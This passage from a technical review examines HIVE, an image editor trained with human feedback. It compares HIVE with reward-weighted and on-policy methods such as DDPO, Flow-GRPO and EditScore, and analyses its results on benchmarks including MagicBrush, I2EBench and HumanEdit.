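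The labels have the same weakness because edits for all instructions are sorted into the same five groups. If edits for a difficult instruction usually fall in the bottom group, the network is rarely trained on that instruction with the label "five out of five", yet it receives that combination when someone uses the editor.

The method could still work, because the network uses the same parameters for all inputs. It can learn from a clean edit of a car that only the named object should change, and apply this to the plant. If so, HIVE acts as a soft filter on the training data, and there is good evidence that cleaner data helps such editors. Labeling each pair with its reward may work better than weighting its loss, because the network then learns from a bad pair what "one out of five" looks like, instead of just learning less from it.

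### Two contemporaries

Two other groups were working on the same problem for text-to-image models. In February 2023, a month before HIVE, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, generated about 27,000 images from 2,700 simple prompts and had people mark them as good or bad. They trained a reward model on these judgements and used its score $r$ as a weight:

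$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{model's images}}\left[-r(x,c)\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\right]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining data}}\left[-\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\right].$$

The second term keeps the model's output close to ordinary images. Human raters found that images matched their prompts up to 47% better, with slightly lower image quality. Lee and colleagues thought on-policy training might do better, but postponed it because of the tuning and engineering it needs.

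Zhang and colleagues say this method "naively" treats rewards as weights, though their own weighted reward loss differs mainly in using the exponential of the reward. The more important difference is in the data. Lee and colleagues trained on the model's own images, up to 60 per prompt, so their weights could favour a good image of a green dog over a bad one. Their reward model also scored the kind of image it had learned from, and neither condition holds in HIVE.

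In *ImageReward* (April 2023), Xu, Liu and colleagues took a more direct route by passing a reward model's gradient straight into the image generator. They trained the reward model, also based on BLIP, on 137,000 comparisons. Passing gradients through a full denoising process is impractical, but they noticed that the reward already distinguished good images from bad ones after 30 of the 40 steps. Their method, ReFL, runs the process without tracking gradients up to a random step between 30 and 40. It then predicts the finished image in one jump, scores it, and updates the generator through that step alone. Training was very unstable when they always used the last step.

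They argue that methods which filter or reweight data depend heavily on the data and improve the model only mildly. Their reward model predicted human choices 63.1% of the time when trained on 1,000 prompts, compared with 65.1% when trained on 8,000. Having only 1,285 ranked sets may therefore have hurt HIVE less than one would expect, although judging edits is a harder task.

### On-policy training becomes practical

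Two months after HIVE appeared, two groups showed that on-policy training could work for Stable Diffusion. Black and colleagues treat each denoising step as a separate decision. The probability of a whole image is intractable, but the probability of one step is a simple Gaussian, so they can calculate it exactly. Their method, DDPO, generates an image, scores it, and makes every step that led to it more likely in proportion to the reward:

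$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\;r(x_0,c)\right].$$

Zhang and colleagues write out the same sum of gradients in their appendix, where they explain why they expected it to be too slow.

Black and colleagues compared DDPO with reward-weighted training on three rewards, two based on file size and one on predicted aesthetic ratings. DDPO reached higher rewards on all three, even when reward-weighted training repeatedly generated new images. They matched the methods by the number of images scored, not by computing time, so the comparison doesn't directly address Zhang and colleagues' concern about the computation required.

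DPOK, by Fan and colleagues, added a KL penalty and compared on-policy training with reward-weighted training on a fixed set of images. Each method used 20,000 images per prompt, far fewer than the 1.45 million pairs used for HIVE's estimate. Human raters preferred the on-policy model for agreement with the prompt and image quality, and the reward-weighted model often produced over-saturated images. Fan and colleagues explain that training on a fixed set can only imitate the good examples in it, while on-policy training can find better images and score them with the reward model. Their main comparison covered only four prompts, with a separate model for each.

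DDPO's on-policy update is similar to HIVE's training objective in that it is also a weighted likelihood, applied to each denoising step, as *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) derives. The weight is the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline for that prompt. Images that score below the baseline get negative weights, so the model learns to avoid them. HIVE's exponential weights are always positive, so they cannot have this effect.

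A different line of work removed the reward model. Solving the formula for $\rho^*$ for the reward gives

$$\mathcal{R}(\tilde{x},c)=\eta\log\frac{\rho^*(\tilde{x}\mid c)}{p(\tilde{x}\mid c)}+\eta\log Z(c).$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. The last term is the same for two images with the same prompt, so it cancels, and the image model can learn directly from the comparisons. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) presents DPO as a simpler and more stable alternative to RLHF, with no reward model to exploit. Diffusion-DPO adapts the method to image models. It adds noise to the preferred and the rejected image and measures how well the model predicts that noise, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model, as *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains. Training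 favours improving more on the preferred image than on the rejected one.

This approach would have avoided both the missing zero and the mismatch between outputs and training images, but it would have limited HIVE's fine-tuning to about 12,850 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a reward model on those comparisons and used it to score 1.45 million training pairs.

By 2025 many image generators used flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the network learns a direction of travel from noise to image. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, brought on-policy training to these models. They add randomness to the normally deterministic sampling so that the model can explore. For each prompt they generate a group of images and compute the advantage of each one as

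$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Subtracting the group's mean removes any offset in the rewards for that prompt. An image then needs a higher reward than others made from the same prompt. Most of HIVE's training pairs don't allow this comparison.

Liu and colleagues also reduced the computation that had deterred Zhang and colleagues. They found that rough images are good enough for learning, so they used 10 denoising steps in training and kept 40 for normal use. On GenEval, a test of object counts, colours and positions, the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rose from 63% to 95%. The method beat reward-weighted training and a flow-matching version of DPO by a large margin, including variants of both that used fresh images. However, the GenEval reward came from rules and object detectors, which makes it much more reliable than a model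 of human taste. When Liu and colleagues trained on a learned preference score without a KL penalty, the images lost their variety. *OP-GRPO* (2026) saves computation by reusing older samples and, unlike HIVE, corrects for the difference between the model that made them and the current one.

### On-policy training for editors

Luo and colleagues applied Flow-GRPO to image editing. They argue that the main obstacle had become the lack of a good reward model, rather than the training method. They also criticise HIVE's reward model for covering few types of edit, learning from outdated editors and not being public.

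Their own reward model, EditScore, is a version of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL. They fine-tuned it on edits that GPT-4.1 had scored, after removing instructions for which even the best edit was poor and sets in which all edits scored about the same. EditScore writes out its reasoning and then gives two scores, one for following the instruction while preserving the rest of the image, and one for visual quality. The reward is the geometric mean of the two, so a beautiful picture that ignores the instruction scores low. Averaging the scores from four runs raised the smallest version's agreement with expert judgements of overall quality from 65.9% to 72.7%.

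They then trained the editor OmniGen2 with groups of 12 edits and 20 denoising steps. Its overall score on GEdit-Bench, where an AI model judges the edits, depended on the source of the reward:

| Reward used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| None (original editor) | 6.28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 6.22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 6.42 |
| EditScore, 7 billion parameters | 6.68 |
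| GPT-4.1 | 6.73 |

Training with the weak reward models was unstable and either improved the editor little or made it worse. Size alone did not fix this, since the untuned 72-billion-parameter model picked the edit that better preserved the rest of the picture only 43.5% of the time. Training with EditScore raised the score of a second editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, from 6.15 to 6.87.

EditScore learned from GPT-4.1, so an AI judge may favor the same kinds of edits. But the trained OmniGen2 also did better on EmuEdit, where its edits preserved more of the input image according to image-similarity measures. Its DINO similarity to the input rose from 0.822 to 0.870. These measures don't test whether an edit follows its instruction.

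Luo and colleagues also compared two equally accurate versions of EditScore, one trained on scores from GPT-4.1 and the other on scores from GPT-5. The GPT-4.1 version spread its scores more widely, and training with it produced a slightly better editor (6.38 against 6.29). They suggest that the spread of rewards can matter more than the annotator's accuracy, but such a small difference is weak evidence for this.

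Their results make HIVE's cautious use of its reward model look more reasonable. An editor trained on-policy can drift toward any image that a weak reward model overrates. HIVE's reward model scores only existing pairs, which limits both the damage from its errors and the possible gain. On-policy training also still takes a lot of compute. Luo and colleagues used 32 H100 GPUs, and most of the training time went to generating edits and updating the editor, with only about a fifth spent on scoring.

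### What Zhang and colleagues released

The HIVE repository has four fine-tuned editors, one for each combination of the two losses with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1. Zhang and colleagues released the training code and data in July 2023. Their instructions include commands for running all four editors, but the only training command is for step 1, the supervised training, on eight GPUs. Other researchers can test the editors and repeat that step, but would have to work out how to train the reward model and fine-tune with its scores largely from the paper, without the value of $\eta$.

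## Testing whether human feedback improved the edits

HIVE was trained on more data than InstructPix2Pix and also on human feedback, so comparing the two editors can't show which change helped. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested three editors: the official InstructPix2Pix, their own step-1 model, and HIVE with the condition reward loss. All three use Stable Diffusion 1.5 and InstructPix2Pix's default guidance settings. Any improvement from InstructPix2Pix to the step-1 model comes from the new supervised data, and any further improvement in HIVE comes from the last round of training, which includes the feedback.

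### Scores on synthetic images

One test uses 15,652 image pairs that Brooks and colleagues generated in the same way as their training data. It relies on two measures from CLIP. Let $x$ be the original image with caption $y$, and $\tilde{x}$ the editor's output, which should match a new caption $\tilde{y}$. With CLIP's image encoder $f$ and text encoder $g$,

$$S_{\mathrm{image}}=\cos\left(f(x),f(\tilde{x})\right),\qquad S_{\mathrm{direction}}=\cos\left(f(\tilde{x})-f(x),\;g(\tilde{y})-g(y)\right).$$

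CLIP image similarity measures how closely the output resembles the input, and directional CLIP similarity measures how well the change in the image matches the change in the caption. An editor that returns the input untouched gets the maximum image similarity of 1, while one that makes drastic changes can score well on directional similarity but lose the rest of the picture. Zhang and colleagues therefore plot a curve of one measure against the other for each editor. A higher curve means the editor preserves more of the original for the same amount of requested change.

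The step-1 model's curve lay above InstructPix2Pix's, and HIVE's lay above the step-1 model's "by a large margin". This supports the claim that feedback reduces over-editing, and is better evidence than the example pictures, such as one where HIVE adds a pond while the other two editors also alter the background. But none of the test images is a real photograph. Brooks and colleagues had also used the same two measures to filter their training pairs, so an editor can do well on this test by reproducing the filtered data more faithfully, whether or not people like the result.

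### Votes on real photographs

For the other test, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, wrote five instructions for each of 200 real photographs. Zhang and colleagues encouraged them to be imaginative and gave "add a horse in the sky" as an example. Three workers then compared two edits for each of the 1,000 instructions. They saw the original image, the instruction and the two edits in shuffled order, and either picked the better edit or called them equally good or equally bad. The majority vote decided each result.

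The step-1 model received about 30% more votes than InstructPix2Pix, and HIVE received about 25% more than the step-1 model. In the March 2023 version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues reported the same 30% gain from the data but only a 10.8% gain from the feedback. The training set grew from 1.32 million to 1.45 million pairs between the versions, but the revision does not explain why the result changed.

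The phrase "25% more votes" is also ambiguous. If it is a ratio, HIVE won 125 comparisons for every 100 that the step-1 model won, a split of about 56% to 44% without ties. If it means percentage points, the split without ties was 62.5% to 37.5%. The paper's wording doesn't settle which is right. The two versions may describe similar results in different units, because a lead of 10.8 percentage points without ties is a split of 55.4% to 44.6%, and 55.4 is 24% more than 44.6. However, the 30% figure stayed the same in both versions, which counts against this explanation.

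Even the smaller reading of the lead, 11 percentage points, is unlikely to be due to chance. With 1,000 instructions and no ties, it is about 3.5 standard errors, or somewhat fewer if the five instructions for each photograph tend to give similar results.

People can prefer one edit to another even when both are bad. Zhang and colleagues also measured how often the editors succeeded on the five most common verbs, which make up about 85% of the verbs in the test. Feedback helped most with "add", raising the success rate from 23.5% to 28.7%, but HIVE still failed at more than 70% of additions. Much of its lead in the vote may have come from edits that were nicer or less destructive but didn't turn a failure into a success. Two details in the 2023 version fit this explanation. HIVE also won a separate vote on image quality, and in one example the other editors produced a beer glass that looked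 unfinished.

### How much depended on the rankings

HIVE had an extra round of training, and its instructions always end with "The image quality is five out of five". Either could improve the edits without any information from human rankings. The obvious control is an editor with the same extra training but randomly assigned quality labels, and Zhang and colleagues don't describe one.

One of HIVE's two losses adds a sentence with a label to the instruction. The weighted reward loss doesn't, yet voters liked its edits about as much, and it scored only slightly lower on the synthetic images. The wording of the label is therefore probably not the main cause of the gain. But the comparison can't rule out the extra training as the cause, because both versions had it.

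The gain from human feedback depends heavily on how the editor receives the reward. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of HIVE that takes the raw reward score as input instead of the text label, and gave it the highest score at test time. HIVE received 25.8% more votes than this version, about the same as its lead over the step-1 model. If voters' preferences are roughly consistent across the comparisons, the raw-score version was no better than the step-1 model, even though it used the same rankings as HIVE. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it overfit to the highest score. This is plausible, since very few training pairs can have had a score that high, while the top label covers a fifth of the dataset, about 290,000 pairs.

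The other ablations, in which Zhang and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time, gave these results:

- Reversed instructions improved HIVE "by a notable margin" in a user vote.
- Halving the training data made HIVE only slightly worse. With 10% of the data, it became worse at large edits.
- Moving from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 2.1 improved HIVE slightly and the step-1 model by more.
- A reward model trained on the outputs of a Stable Diffusion 1.5 editor also worked for fine-tuning a 2.1 editor. Voters liked the results about as much as with a reward model trained on 2.1 outputs.

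Because the reward model transfers, researchers who upgrade the base model may not have to collect new rankings. However, the larger gain for the step-1 model suggests that feedback adds less when the base model is better.

Zhang and colleagues also had ChatGPT sort the 1,000 instructions by type. It classified 508 as adding or removing objects, 219 as manipulating them, 134 as adjusting an attribute such as colour, 133 as changing the overall style, and 6 as other edits, such as zooming. HIVE's lead over the step-1 model was largest for adding, removing and manipulating objects. These edits should leave most of the picture unchanged, whereas a change of style affects all of it, so the pattern fits the idea that feedback mainly taught the model to avoid unnecessary changes.

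### Failures that ranking could not fix

Zhang and colleagues describe three common kinds of failure. HIVE can rarely "zoom in". It often goes wrong when an instruction includes a number or a position, such as "two" or "on the right". It also still sometimes edits the wrong object. The first figure shows HIVE correctly following "change the plant color to blue", but in a later figure it recolors something else when told to "change the plant color to red".

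A ranking can only favour a good edit if there is one among the five. Suppose each attempt at an "add" instruction succeeds independently 23.5% of the time. Then the chance that a set of five contains at least one success is

$$1-(1-0.235)^5\approx 0.74.$$

If the editor succeeds only 1% of the time, as it might for zooming, the chance that a set contains a successful edit falls to 5%. In the other 95% of sets, the annotator can only choose the least bad of the failed edits.

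The images in HIVE's fixed training set don't come from the step-1 model, so they could have supplied the missing examples. But Prompt-to-Prompt made them by copying the layout of the original, and zooming in or moving an object changes the layout, as adding a second object often does. The data problem that Zhang and colleagues blame for the zoom failures may therefore also explain many of the failures with position and counting. Feedback can still help when the model chooses the wrong object, because some of the five edits may well colour the right one, but it evidently did not help enough.

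### MagicBrush

Other researchers have since tested HIVE against the official InstructPix2Pix. None of the three tests below includes the step-1 model, so they measure the combined effect of the extra data and the feedback.

In *MAGICBRUSH*, Zhang, Mo and colleagues (2023) had workers edit real photographs with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. The workers marked the region to change and kept trying until they had a good result, and the researchers checked the edits. This gave 8,807 edits for training and 1,053 for testing. Two test scores matter most here. DINO measures how similar the editor's output is to the human-approved edit, using an image model of the same name. CLIP-T measures how similar the output is to a short description of the edited part.

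| Editor | DINO, single edit | DINO, series of edits | CLIP-T, single edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.7428 | 0.6177 | 0.2764 |
| HIVE | 0.7500 | 0.6463 | 0.2752 |
| InstructPix2Pix, fine-tuned on MagicBrush | 0.8987 | 0.8273 | 0.2781 |
| HIVE, fine-tuned on MagicBrush | 0.8655 | 0.7891 | 0.2812 |

HIVE and InstructPix2Pix performed almost equally on single edits. HIVE's lead on DINO was larger when the editor carried out up to three instructions in a row, each applied to its previous output. This is consistent with HIVE changing the rest of the picture slightly less at each step.

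Fine-tuning on fewer than 9,000 human-checked edits raised DINO scores far more than all of HIVE's additional data and feedback had. Part of the difference arose because workers made the training and test edits in the same way with the same tool. After this fine-tuning, InstructPix2Pix overtook HIVE on DINO, so the earlier feedback gave HIVE no lasting advantage on that measure.

These scores don't refute the vote in the HIVE paper, because they are a poor guide to what people prefer. DINO compares the output with a single reference image, although an instruction such as "add a dog to the garden" can be followed well in many ways. It also favours editors that change the photograph very little, since most of the reference is identical to the original. Text2LIVE, an older method, scored 0.8807 on DINO, well above the original InstructPix2Pix. But when people compared four methods on 100 examples,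 they never chose Text2LIVE as the best at following the instruction, and chose the original InstructPix2Pix 33 times.

Fine-tuning InstructPix2Pix on MagicBrush raised its DINO score by 0.156. When people compared the fine-tuned editor directly with the original, they preferred its instruction following in 40 cases and the original's in 35, with 25 ties. Its lead in image quality was clearer, at 48 to 33. Since such a large DINO difference came with a lead of only five votes on instruction following, the 0.007 difference between HIVE and InstructPix2Pix is almost no help in predicting which of the two people would prefer.

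It is also unclear which HIVE model produced these scores. Zhang, Mo and colleagues used the official code with its default settings. They describe HIVE as fine-tuned with the reward model, which rules out the step-1 model, but they don't say which loss or which version of Stable Diffusion it used.

### I2EBench and HumanEdit

In *I2EBench*, Ma, Ji and colleagues (2024) used more specific questions. For six of the benchmark's 16 measures, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4V a question about the edited image, such as how many cats are on the shoe rack, and compared its reply with a human-written answer. They tested eight editors on about 140 images per type of edit, first with instructions written by people and then with ChatGPT's rewordings. In the table, region accuracy measures how well the editor preserved the area outside the edit, on a scale from 0 to 100. The other figures are percentages of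 correct results.

| Type of edit | HIVE | InstructPix2Pix | HIVE, reworded | InstructPix2Pix, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 18.6 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| Direction | 47.1 | 37.1 | 43.6 | 47.9 |
| Removing an object | 42.1 | 25.0 | 12.9 | 7.1 |
| Replacing an object | 86.4 | 44.3 | 67.9 | 47.1 |
| Replacing the background | 74.3 | 65.7 | 85.0 | 65.7 |
| Changing a colour | 30.0 | 49.3 | 35.0 | 43.6 |
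| Region accuracy | 58.2 | 61.6 | 62.0 | 61.3 |

HIVE was much better at replacing objects. It was worse at changing colours, which is surprising given the plant example. On counting and direction, which editor did better depended on the wording. The gap in counting was only seven images, so it is probably noise. The extra data and feedback did not clearly help with two of HIVE's known failures.

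Some of HIVE's gains may be limited to particular wordings. The original instructions for removing objects mostly follow the pattern "remove … from the image", and HIVE's success rate on removal fell from 42.1% to 12.9% when the wording varied. Its reversed training instructions, such as "remove the dog", follow a similar pattern, which may be why it did so well on the original wording. InstructPix2Pix's success rate also fell sharply. Ma and colleagues found that editors that use a large language model to interpret the instruction were generally less affected by changes in wording.

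The region accuracy results don't support the claim that HIVE preserves more of the picture, since it was behind with the original wording and barely ahead with the new wording. The replacement score reflects only whether GPT-4V detected the new object, so an editor that made many other changes could still get a perfect score.

Bai, Chow and colleagues (2024), in *HumanEdit*, found a much larger advantage for HIVE. They also compared outputs with reference edits that people had made using DALL-E 2, mostly from high-resolution photographs. On their core set of 400 images, the Stable Diffusion 1.5 version of HIVE scored 0.704 on DINO, against 0.535 for InstructPix2Pix. HIVE led on all six types of edit, with the widest gap for removing objects (0.656 against 0.419). The CLIP-T scores were nearly equal (0.256 and 0.253), so HIVE's advantage was mainly in how closely the whole picture resembled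 the reference.

InstructPix2Pix did far worse here than on MagicBrush, while HIVE's score fell only a little. Larger photographs or different settings could be responsible, and Bai and colleagues warn that implementation differences may make the comparisons unfair. Their result for HIVE on the full set of 5,751 images appears to be a mistake. All five numbers, including a DINO score of 0.773, are identical to those in the MagicBrush paper for another method, SD-SDEdit. But HIVE's DINO scores for the six types of edit average about 0.712 when weighted by the number of images.

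InstructPix2Pix fine-tuned on MagicBrush beat both editors on the core set, with a DINO score of 0.812. This is better evidence for the value of human-checked edits than the fine-tuned model's result on MagicBrush itself, although the reference images again came from DALL-E 2.

### Current editors on the same kinds of edit

By 2026, editors had become much better at the problem HIVE was meant to solve. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) presents results for 29 editors on 2,388 tasks, judged by an AI model. On ordinary edits, InstructPix2Pix scored 1.34 for preserving what should stay the same, and the open model FLUX.2 Dev scored 4.16, apparently out of 5. Their scores for following the instruction were 1.98 and 4.24.

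Progress was slower on edits that involve movement, actions or interactions between objects. These include moving an object to another place, a problem similar to HIVE's trouble with position. FLUX.2 Dev preserved the rest of the picture well (4.36) but scored only 3.23 for following the instruction, so current editors can still leave a scene intact without making the requested change. The category averages don't score zooming and counting separately, although the ordinary edits include changing an object's size.

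Across all tasks, including some that require reasoning or several input images, InstructPix2Pix scored 1.19. Qwen-Image-Edit, the best open model, scored 2.69, and the best proprietary model scored 3.99.

Judging the edits remains difficult too. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* also tests 21 reward models on 2,251 pairs of edits. Many of these pairs come from a single editor, as HIVE's rankings did. General-purpose multimodal models did better overall than the open reward models built for image editing, including ones trained on human preferences.
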